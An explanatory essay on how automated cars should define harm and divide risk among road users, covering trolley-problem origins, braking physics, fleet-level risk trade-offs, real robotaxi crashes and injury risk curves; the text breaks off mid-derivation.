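# How automated cars should define harm and whom they should protect

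## What moral choices does a driving system make?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without continuous human input. Some cars with these systems still need a person to watch the road, while others need nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offered driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Like any car, an automated car puts people at risk, and its software affects how much of the risk falls on passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Much of the ethics of automated driving is an argument about how to divide that risk.

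The argument usually begins with an imagined emergency. A pedestrian steps in front of a car carrying one passenger, too close for the car to brake in time. The car can either stay on course and hit the pedestrian or swerve into a barrier and injure the passenger. A situation like this, in which every available path will probably injure someone, is called a dilemma case. Critics object that such cases hardly ever occur on real roads, but they do at least make the disputed choice clear.

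### From the tram to the car

The case descends from one in Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot first described a pilot who steers a crashing aeroplane towards a less inhabited area, then used the tram to make the numbers exact. Most people agree that the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of a judge who frames and executes an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages, even though this also trades one life for five. Foot wanted to know what makes the two cases morally different.

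Foot answered by distinguishing the duty not to injure people from the duty to help them. The driver has a duty not to injure any of the six people, but he cannot avoid injuring someone, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge must weigh a duty not to injure against a duty to help, and Foot held that the duty to help is generally less strict. Later philosophers, especially Judith Jarvis Thomson, moved the choice from the driver to a bystander, who can throw a switch in one case or push somebody in front of the trolley in another. The trolley problem proper is the puzzle of why people judge these two cases so differently.

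Nyholm, in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), dates the first papers on the subject in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014, a few years after legal scholars began writing about it. He gives two trolley-style cases. In one, a car with five passengers is about to hit a heavy obstacle and can avoid it only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill one pedestrian. In the other, the car has one passenger and there are five people on the pavement.

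Foot's distinction separates these cases in a way that is sometimes overlooked. In the standard case the car itself injures someone whichever way it goes, so it resembles her tram driver, and her advice would be to do the least injury. In Nyholm's cases the person on the pavement is in no danger until the car turns. That looks more like the judge's position, though one could reply that the car also carried its passengers towards the obstacle. Even where her advice clearly applies, it is of little use to a programmer without a way to measure injuries and a decision on whether injuries to passengers and pedestrians count equally.

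Nyholm is sceptical of relying on the trolley literature, for reasons he worked out with Jilles Smids. Trolley cases include only a few morally relevant facts and set aside questions of responsibility, which are central in real traffic. They also assume that the outcome of each option is certain, though Foot herself remarked that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. A programmer knows even less than the tram driver, since she does not know which emergencies the car will meet. She can work with risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm she expects from it.

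### Where the judgement enters

An automated car repeats a series of steps as it drives, starting with data from its sensors. The version of Mercedes-Benz's driving software that Bierenkoven tested in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (2026) uses ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors. Many other cars add lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception software turns the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable identity, such as pedestrian, bicycle or lorry. Prediction software then estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds. The planner compares possible trajectories for the car over those seconds, each a path with its speeds, and selects one. Control software converts that trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, and the cycle repeats a fraction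 of a second later.

A rule about whom to protect can't help a person whom the earlier stages of the driving system have failed to identify. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian death of its kind. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) recounts from the official investigation that the perception software detected her about six seconds before the collision but kept relabelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. As a result, the prediction and planning modules never produced a reasonable way to avoid her.

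The value judgement is easiest to see in the planner. Physics can predict the probable injury from each trajectory, such as a broken leg for the pedestrian on one and a concussion for the passenger on another, but someone has to decide which injury is worse. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, argues more generally in *Ethics and Autonomous Cars* that any design that trades one harm against another, such as striking object x instead of object y, requires a value judgement.

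Engineers also make a moral choice outside the planner when they decide how likely it must be that an object is a person before the car brakes hard. This seemingly technical threshold divides risk between people. Suppose the perception software gives a dark shape ahead a 10 per cent chance of being a person. If the threshold is 10 per cent, the car will often brake hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags, each time exposing its passengers and the driver behind to a small risk of a rear-end collision. Raising the threshold to 50 per cent reduces that risk but leaves more risk with pedestrians in dark clothes.

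Some companies do not separate the stages. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026) describes the "end-to-end" design that Tesla favours, in which one neural network learns to turn camera images into driving commands. Developers still make judgements when they choose the examples the network learns from and decide what counts as good driving, but these judgements are harder to identify because no engineer has typed in a ranking.

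### Who is driving

Cars vary in how much of this chain they run without human help. The engineering standards body SAE International defines the usual scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and gives example features in a one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, sets out who drives and who watches at each level.

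| Level and name | Who drives, who watches | Example | Partly automated car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | The human does both | Blind-spot warning, automatic emergency braking | No |
| 1, Driver Assistance | The human does both; the system helps with steering or speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control | No |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human supervises constantly and remains the driver | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together | Yes |
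| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | The system drives; the human takes over on request | Traffic-jam chauffeur | Yes |
| 4, High Driving Automation | The system drives within set limits; nobody has to take over | Local driverless taxi | No |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | The system drives everywhere, in all conditions | As Level 4, without the limits | No |

A partly automated car is one in which a human must supervise the system or be ready to take over from it. Strictly, the level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a car park. SAE International uses "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5, but the broader sense of the term also includes Level 2 software.

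Most cars that private buyers can get are at Level 2 or below. BMW and Mercedes-Benz, which brought Level 3 cars to market, are now moving back towards more capable Level 2 systems, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). In October 2026, Tesla owners could still get only the supervised version of its software, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). But Daily Sabah's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers' for $29,990* (2026) reports that a month later Tesla had begun inviting selected customers to buy a car with no steering wheel or pedals, for use only inside zones that the company supports.

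A driving system can face moral choices below Level 4. The levels in the table describe the role that the design gives to the human, and SAE International states that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. When a pedestrian steps out in front of a Level 2 car, the software may well be steering. Teslarati reports that in September 2026 Tesla began to release a function that can take over from a person who is driving manually if a crash is imminent and braking may not be enough. It can then steer into another lane or towards the shoulder, which is the same swerve as in the standard dilemma case, although the car legally has a human driver.

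### The same choice on an ordinary road

A driving system can face a moral choice even when no collision is imminent. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist while a lorry travels in the lane on the other side. The gap between cyclist and lorry is 4.3 metres and the car is 1.9 metres wide, which leaves 2.4 metres of clearance to divide between them. The planner can leave 1.2 metres on each side. It can instead give the cyclist 1.5 metres and the lorry 0.9, which makes contact less likely if the cyclist wobbles but more likely if the lorry drifts. Or it can stay behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, which delays the passenger and may tempt an impatient driver behind to do something dangerous.

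On almost every such occasion, nothing happens whichever option the planner picks, but its choice still puts the risk on one person rather than another. Traffic law may set a minimum passing distance, but it doesn't settle how much more room to leave. Lin argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that some driving decisions are more than "a mechanical application of traffic laws". In work that Chen and colleagues summarise, he includes among these decisions how sharply to brake, how much distance to keep from other vehicles, and how to pass cyclists.

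The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan says in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* that people who dismiss dilemma cases as extremely rare are missing the point. He argues that the trolley problem is an abstraction that captures trade-offs, and that a car's position in its lane or its style of overtaking trades risk to cyclists against risk to others. He seems right that the moral choice lies in such trade-offs. But people's verdicts on the trolley problem may not carry over to lane position, since a certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise may call for different principles.

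### Two questions in one number

A planner that compares trajectories by risk needs a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a score so that the planner can take the lowest. A very simple one would be

$$C = \sum_i w_i \, p_i \, h_i$$

where, for each person $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that the trajectory leads to a collision that hurts them, $h_i$ is how bad the injury would be, and $w_i$ is how much that person's harm counts. The probabilities are a matter of prediction, however difficult. The other two terms are answers to different questions: what counts as harm, and whose harm counts for how much.

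Invented numbers for the standard case show how each can change the outcome. If the car stays on course and brakes, it has a 50 per cent chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian. If it swerves, the passenger has a 90 per cent chance of a moderate injury.

- Count every injury as 1 and everyone equally. Staying scores 0.5 and swerving 0.9, so the car stays on course.
- Count a serious injury as four times a moderate one. Staying now scores 2.0 and swerving still 0.9, so the car swerves.
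- Keep that scale, but let the passenger's harm count three times as much as the pedestrian's. Swerving rises to 2.7 against 2.0, and the car stays on course again.

Only the definition of harm changed between the first and second lines, and only the weight on a person changed between the second and third. People who argue about whether a car "should minimise harm" often treat these as one question. A narrow definition counts only physical harm, meaning bodily injury from a collision or a manoeuvre, and leaves out fear, insult, delay and damage to property. Engineers can hope to measure physical harm, but that still leaves open how much weight each person should get, and setting every $w_i$ to 1 is itself a choice about that. Equal weights also do not produce equal treatment in practice. The same impact usually injures a vulnerable road user (a person without a vehicle body around them) more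 than a passenger with a seat belt and an airbag, so a formula with equal weights will often direct the danger towards the passenger.

### A rule is not a reflex

Human drivers face the same situations, but nobody expects them to follow a formula. In an interview on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), the host suggested to Lin that society generally does not blame a driver who simply could not stop. Lin agreed, because the driver's swerve is an unplanned reflex, though perhaps a bad one. He said that programming a car for the same moment is "pre-scripting the accident". In an article also listed by Stanford CIS, Lin goes further, saying that a death from programmed behaviour "looks more like premeditated homicide".

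Lin's comparison with homicide goes too far, because an engineer who gives the cyclist 1.2 metres instead of 1.5 is not aiming at anyone's death, as a murderer is. Neither is Foot's tram driver. If the man on the track survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not get down and kill him. But Lin is right that the engineer cannot plead panic. She has months to think and colleagues to consult, so it is fair to ask for her reasons.

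A car's designers cannot avoid moral choices by handing control back to a human in every emergency because, as Nyholm notes, human reactions are often too slow. If they give the car no special instructions for a dilemma, it will still do something, such as brake in its lane, and that response is a policy somebody wrote or left in place.

A driver who habitually passes cyclists too closely endangers the cyclists on one route, but a driving system repeats the same habit across a whole fleet. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Suppose, using invented figures, that one ride in ten includes a pass like the one beside the lorry, and that a slightly tighter setting raises the chance of touching the cyclist by one in a million. At September's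 rate of rides, the setting would add nearly two collisions a year in California, although no rider or cyclist could notice the difference. Tesla's supervised software had about 1.7 million paying customers by December, according to Elon Musk's figure in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). A company can also correct a mistake in all its cars at once. After one of Google's cars ran into a bus in February 2016, Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to update the software in its cars.

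Automation also changes who makes the choice. A driver who steers into a barrier to miss a child takes the risk herself, whereas an engineer who programs a car to do the same imposes that risk on a stranger. The engineer also works for a company whose customers are the passengers, and surveys suggest that people want other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own cars to protect them. Nyholm describes proposals to return the choice to the person in the car. Jason Millar argues that a car should act as a proxy for its owner's ethical outlook, and Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" that the current user can turn. Lin has called owner-chosen settings a "terrible idea" because some owners might choose on racist grounds, and Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone is safer if all cars follow the same settings.

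A knob on the dashboard would give pedestrians no say in whom the car saves. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book on the subject Hölzer reviews in *Enter Technico* (2025), conclude that this decision belongs to the public, whether or not the public wants it.

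## What happens in real emergencies, with or without a human driver?

Some engineers say dilemma cases will never happen, which would leave the public little to decide. David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, told interviewers that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He said an automated car must never get into such a situation because its engineers design it to avoid one and never to react too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes that the trolley problem is realistic.

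"Must never" describes a design goal and doesn't show that the cars meet it. Good engineering can prevent most of the emergencies that a car would cause itself, for instance by driving too fast past parked vans. It can do much less about emergencies that others cause. Lin gives the example of pedestrians and animals that dart in front of a moving car, and cites estimates that deer cause more than a million crashes a year in the United States. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, adapts an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves into its path. The car has made no mistake that better software would correct, but its options are to brake and still hit the bus or to swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

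The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose work Keeling discusses, gives the engineers a better argument than Twohig's. He thinks a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car going fast enough to face one probably lacks the control to choose. Simple physics shows how large the gap between those speeds is.

### Ten metres at 50 km/h

Imagine a pedestrian who steps out at a distance $d$ in front of a car travelling at speed $v$. If the brakes take hold after a delay $t$ and then slow the car at a steady rate $a$, the car reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

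$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - vt)}$$

The term in brackets is the distance left for braking. If it is zero or less, the car arrives at full speed. If the whole expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, and it brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

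| Delay before braking | Distance covered in the delay | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 21 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 32 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 43 km/h |
| 1 s | The full 10 m | 50 km/h |

Even with no delay, the car needs 12.1 metres to stop, so it still hits the pedestrian. A delay of a fifth of a second raises the impact speed by about half, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and the delay leaves less distance for braking. The danger to the pedestrian grows faster than the speed. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) quotes Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander's finding that a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

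Choosing a victim does much less good than braking earlier. If one person stands in the car's path and another beside it, the choice determines which of them the car hits, whereas earlier braking makes the injury milder for either one. Slowing down before anyone appears helps even more. A car travelling at 40 km/h instead of 50, with the same 0.2-second delay, stops about six centimetres short of the pedestrian.

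Keeping Twohig's "never" would also require driving very slowly. If a child steps out from behind a van two metres ahead, a car with a 0.2-second delay can stop in time only if it is doing about 15 km/h or less. A car that passed every parked van at that speed would come close to keeping the promise, but few people would pay to ride in it. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues describe a similar conflict at a crossing with poor visibility, where the car can either slow down for people who may be there or keep the traffic moving.

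### What a swerve adds

Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". The philosopher Davnall gives a physical reason for this. Tyres can transmit only a limited force to the road, and braking and steering both use part of it. If together they exceed the limit, the tyres start to slide and grip less. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less hard than it could or risk a skid, in which it may spin and strike something with its side, where its passengers have less protection.

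The same hypothetical pedestrian shows the size of the effect. Suppose the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in any direction, and the car uses all of it to steer. To miss a person standing in the middle of its path, a car 1.9 metres wide has to move about 1.2 metres sideways, which takes 0.55 seconds. The car travels 7.6 metres in that time, so in theory it can steer around somebody it could not stop for.

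The swerving car is still doing 50 km/h, and it is also moving sideways at about 16 km/h. By the time it has straightened up, it is 2.4 metres to one side, which on a city street usually means the pavement or the oncoming lane. It would hit anyone standing there at 50 km/h, whereas braking would have cut the impact with the first pedestrian to 21 km/h. A delay of 0.2 seconds also leaves the car without enough room to clear the pedestrian, so it clips them at full speed, when braking after the same delay would have cut the impact to 32 km/h.

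These figures suggest that Himmelreich is close to right about city streets but less obviously right about fast roads. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts instantly can stop for a person more than 12.1 metres away and cannot steer around one nearer than 7.6 metres. It has a choice to make only in the 4.5 metres between, where it can steer around the person but cannot stop in time. It covers that gap in a third of a second. Below about 32 km/h the gap disappears, since the car can stop for anyone it could steer around. At 100 km/h the gap is 33 metres long, although few engineers would trust a car to use all its grip for steering at that speed.

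The arithmetic leaves out some of the uncertainty on real roads. Davnall imagines a group of schoolchildren who run into the road while their teacher stands at the side. If the car swerves towards the teacher, the children may jump back onto the pavement and into its new path. The sensors may also miss people behind the front row of a crowd, or somebody about to step out of a shop. A car that brakes in a straight line is at least easier to avoid, because it behaves as other people expect.

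Davnall concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line, even when the roadside looks empty, because the verge may hide a bump or a ditch. This seems too strong when the next lane is clear and the car's sensors have monitored it for several seconds. Tesla's new function for steering out of an imminent crash is meant for such situations, and there is no dilemma if the lane is in fact empty. Davnall's case is much stronger when there is a person on each path.

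But she limits her argument to emergencies with one moving vehicle, and admits that braking does little against a lorry coming head-on. The bus on the bridge is this kind of emergency. Lin adds that hard braking can itself be dangerous on a wet road or when another driver is following too closely. So the engineers' answer works better for the pedestrian who steps out, which is the case people usually imagine, than for danger from other vehicles.

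Keeling also argues that imaginary dilemmas would be useful even if no automated car ever met one, because they can show which features of an action matter. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which physicists use because it describes real gases well enough, although no ideal gas exists. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and an automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into him and killing him. Keeling thinks it would be permissible for the car to brake instead, although more people would die, so he concludes that avoiding harm cannot be the only thing that matters.

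Keeling's reply successfully defends thought experiments, but only as tests for principles. He accepts that they make poor instructions for a car, which may be unable to determine even how many people a collision would involve.

### A dilemma spread over a fleet

Twohig's claim concerns a single car in a single emergency, but the "statistical" version of the dilemma doesn't require an emergency. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan start from the common ground that automated cars should save lives, which leaves open whose lives they should save. The bull bar in the title is a rigid metal frame on the front of a car that protects the car but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. People who fit bull bars don't choose a victim, but a country with many of them can expect more pedestrian deaths than it would have without them. Small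 patterns in how software drives can have the same effect.

A patent granted to Google in 2014 describes one such habit. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a lorry on its left and a small car on its right, moves slightly away from the lorry and towards the small car. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet does this 100 million times a year. If its cars stayed in the centre of the lane, they would have 12 collisions with lorries and 12 with small cars. With the shift, they would have 6 with lorries and 16 with small cars. The total falls from 24 to 22, and the worst crashes become rarer. However, the people in small cars, who were not consulted, are involved in four more collisions a year.

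In any one of these passes, the risk to the small car rises by only four in 100 million, and no log file would record a dilemma. But there are so many passes that the extra collisions are close to certain, as with the gap left for a cyclist.

Unlike in the tram case, no one can say in advance which small-car drivers will be hurt, so the software does not pick out a victim, and the same people may benefit from the fleet's caution on other roads. The engineers also have an option that Foot's driver lacked: they can have the car drop back until it is no longer between the two vehicles, which lowers the risk to both and delays the car by a few seconds. Slowing down resolves many statistical dilemmas in this way, but each time the developer has to decide how much delay the extra safety is worth.

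Suryana and colleagues think researchers should pay more attention to ordinary situations like these than to rare life-and-death choices. They point out that United Nations guidelines set a "competent and careful" human driver as the standard for automated cars in situations such as another car cutting in. These situations are ethically easy because everybody gains if the car reacts well.

Researchers asked 18 specialists about a harder case, in which a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with solid double lines, the oncoming lane is empty and the passenger is in a hurry. The specialists consistently put safety first but allowed some flexibility about the traffic rule. The researchers found the first specialists through their own professional networks, so the interviews show how some experts reason, but they don't measure how often cars face such conflicts.

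### Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica

Three collisions between automated cars and pedestrians have drawn official investigations in the United States, and they look different from the textbook dilemma.

The Uber test car whose software kept relabelling a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 was travelling at about 70 km/h. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. At that speed, the car was then more than 100 metres away and needed only about 24 metres to stop. Gentle braking would have saved her without hurting anyone, so there was no need to choose between two people.

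The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even then, hard braking would have removed most of the car's speed. But Uber's engineers had programmed the system to wait one second before acting, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. They relied on the safety driver to deal with real dangers, but she had been looking at her phone. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took the wheel almost as the car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

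The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of its drivers. The one-second pause, which the engineers had chosen long before the crash, is the most interesting detail for the ethics of driving software. It reduced needless stops but increased the danger to pedestrians.

The emergency in San Francisco in October 2023 began with a human driver's mistake. The driver's car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard, but ran her over and stopped on top of her. It then started moving again to pull over and, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, dragged her about six metres, reaching about 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

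Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was supposed to clear the lane. The first impact resembled the accidents philosophers imagine, because somebody else caused it and the car had almost no time to react. Pulling over afterward involved no dilemma, since staying still would have delayed some traffic by a few minutes. Cruise's engineers had made pulling over the default after minor collisions, which was sensible, but they hadn't made sure that the car could detect a person underneath it.

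A Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) reports that this happened during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran across the street from behind one of those vehicles. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

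If the car braked at 8 m/s², it slowed from 27 to about 10 km/h in about 0.6 seconds and just over three metres. Braking 0.2 seconds later would have roughly doubled the impact speed, to 20 km/h. At 27 km/h, steering would have been no better than braking. By Waymo's figures, the car reacted well once the child appeared.

Federal investigators are looking into whether the car should have been doing 27 km/h on that street at that hour. Both speeds come from Waymo. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January and lists it as open. The NTSB is running its own investigation and says all aspects of the crash are still under review, so it has not yet determined a probable cause. KQED reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

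The minutes after the collision also went better than in San Francisco. The NTSB says a Waymo employee in Michigan, who was assisting the car remotely, called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. A person who knew about the collision took part in the decision to move the car.

In all three cases, the outcome depended on choices about braking thresholds, speed near hidden pedestrians and behaviour after a crash. The cases show that a company can cause grave harm through its safety settings without its car ever facing a dilemma over whom to hit. Three cases are too few to show that such dilemmas do not occur, and investigators tend to look at unusual crashes.

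### Who acts when a human is supposed to help

The safety driver in Tempe had to supervise the automated system, just as the owner of a Level 2 car does. People do this badly because the system works nearly all the time, so they have almost nothing to do.

At Level 3, the driver may look away until the system signals them to take over. Lin cites simulator experiments, from 2016 or earlier, in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings, depending on what they had been doing, such as reading or napping. Typical accidents leave one or two seconds to react. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in two seconds and more than 500 metres in 40. A driver can grab the wheel in much less than 40 seconds, but without knowing what is in the next lane.

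A well-designed Level 3 system does not hand control to the driver in an emergency. The United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds after a normal takeover request before the car begins to stop itself, and it requires the system to respond by itself if a collision is imminent. Handovers are for foreseeable changes, such as the end of a motorway or heavy rain. The software and the people who wrote it therefore determine any moral choice in the last two seconds before a collision.

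At Level 2, the driver can usually override the system at any moment by braking or steering, and the system may also disengage without much warning. If it does so half a second before a collision, the software has tracked every object around the car but no longer controls the car. The driver now has control but has seen perhaps one of those objects and cannot move a foot to the brake in time. Neither can choose the outcome, which depends on what the wheels and brakes were doing at the handover. The designer who set the moment of the handover has still influenced who gets hurt, whoever the law later holds responsible.

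Overriding the system can also create the danger. Waymo said an employee was driving manually when one of its cars hit a motorcyclist in south London on 27 June 2026, according to O'Malley (2026) in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...*. Many people online had treated a photograph of the scene as proof that driverless cars are unsafe. O'Malley understands that the software drove until the car stopped in a queue, where the employee switched it off, pulled out to turn right and hit the motorcycle. The motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards. O'Malley is an enthusiast and relies on the company for his account, but the case shows why collision reports need to record who was driving in the final seconds.

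Manufacturers seem to have become less interested in Level 3. S&P Global and Caradisiac, both secondary sources, report that BMW and Mercedes-Benz have retreated to Level 2. Caradisiac adds that their Level 3 systems were approved only in Germany and the United States, under very restrictive conditions. With Level 2, drivers no longer get a formal request to take over or permission to look away. They still have the harder task of noticing, without being asked, that the software is about to make a mistake.

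### What the injury figures can show

Robotaxis have no driver to fall back on, so their crash records are better evidence of how the software performs. Most of the figures come from Waymo. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January of that year. They compared the cars' injury crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 79 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 85 per cent fewer with a suspected serious injury or worse. They also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

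The paper went through peer review, and American companies have to report such crashes to NHTSA, which makes it hard to hide a serious one. But Waymo employees wrote it and chose the human benchmark, the most delicate part of the calculation because people leave many minor crashes unreported. The estimate for serious injuries is also based on only a handful of crashes. An analysis of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re is somewhat more independent, though Waymo took part in it. It found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

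Fully independent research is scarcer, and its findings differ. In 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding at the University of Central Florida compared crashes of automated and human-driven cars in matching conditions. The automated cars did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times those of human-driven cars at dawn or dusk and about twice as high in turns. The data covered crashes only up to 2022 and included several early test cars, and comparing crashes with other crashes cannot give a rate per mile. The results therefore do not contradict Waymo's, but they are a reason to be careful with averages over all conditions.

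The child in Santa Monica was hurt, which contradicts O'Malley's claim that nobody is dying or getting hurt on the many robotaxi journeys people take every day. None of the other sources makes so strong a claim. A large reduction in injuries is good evidence that the cars brake early and avoid dangerous situations, which is most of what Twohig promises, but it's weak evidence about how they handle dilemma cases.

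One reason is that dilemma cases may be too rare to count. Even if someone had checked all 56.7 million miles and found none, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as three in 56.7 million miles, or about one in 19 million. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. If automated cars drove all those miles and met dilemma cases at that rate, they would face nearly 160,000 a year.

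The other reason is that a crash total does not record what the car could have done instead. Two fleets could have the same number of injuries even if one always protected its passengers and the other always protected pedestrians. Even Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists do not show how its software weighs their safety, because the two groups have different kinds of accidents and human drivers endanger them in different ways. To find out, an investigator would need to see the trajectories the planner rejected before each collision and the risk it had assigned to each person for each trajectory.

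## Can harm be defined by physical impact?

A planner calculates the risk to a person by multiplying a probability by a harm, so its programmers have to give it a way to calculate harm. Because there is no time to simulate what each possible collision would do to a knee or a skull, the planner needs a short formula that converts what the sensors can measure, mainly speeds, directions and sizes, into a number for the likely injury.

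Engineers derive such a formula from records of real crashes. They fit a curve that links how fast the vehicles were going to how badly people were injured.

### Grading an injury

Doctors and crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for one that is almost always fatal. A bruise scores 1, a broken shin bone usually scores 2 (moderate), and a broken thigh bone scores 3 (serious). Because people in crashes often have several injuries, each with its own grade, researchers use the highest, called the maximum AIS (MAIS). MAIS3+ means the worst injury is serious or above. A person with one broken thigh bone counts as MAIS3, and so does a person with two broken thigh bones and a broken arm.

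Most pedestrians hit by cars have injuries below that level. Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, cite German data in which about 88 per cent of pedestrian collisions caused injuries rated MAIS2 or lower. Leg injuries were the most common, occurring in 67 per cent of cases, and head injuries occurred in about half.

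The scale isn't purely physical, because its grades take account of treatment, impairment and quality of life as well as tissue damage, as the same three Waymo researchers note. An engineer who uses it therefore accepts someone else's judgment of how a punctured lung compares with a broken leg. But the people who made that judgment were grading injuries rather than patients, and they did it long before any particular crash.

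### From crash records to a curve

Many of the curves come from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), which holds detailed reconstructions of thousands of collisions from more than two decades. The American Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is a nationally representative sample of crashes reported to the police. American police grade each injury with a letter, from K for killed to O for no apparent injury, so researchers who want grades on the medical scale, MAIS, have to convert the letters. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) converts them with a procedure from NHTSA. Monfort and Mueller work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

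The speeds in crash records are often estimates. In one of the two databases that Monfort and Mueller combined, a panel of experts estimated the impact speed using evidence from the scene and reconstruction software. In the other, investigators took the speed from the car's data recorder where they could, and otherwise estimated it from evidence such as how far the impact had thrown the pedestrian.

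Each crash either did or did not cause a MAIS3+ injury, so the records amount to a long list of speeds with a yes or no beside each. Logistic regression is the standard method for finding the S-shaped curve that fits such a list best. For pedestrians aged 15 and over whom the front of a car hits, Campolettano and colleagues use

$$p(\text{AIS3+}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4.257 - 0.073\,v}}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed at impact in km/h. They simplified it from a curve that Lubbe and colleagues had fitted to the German records, by averaging over pedestrians' ages. The chance of a serious injury reaches one half when the exponent is zero, at about 58 km/h. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds by $e^{0.073}$, or about 1.08.

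### The harm model in a planner

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a curve of this kind into a working planner at the Technical University of Munich. Their harm value $H$ runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm.

The planner first calculates delta-v, the change in velocity that the collision would cause. A person moving steadily at 100 km/h is unhurt until something changes that speed abruptly, which is why delta-v is a better guide to injury than speed alone. For road user A in a collision with road user B,

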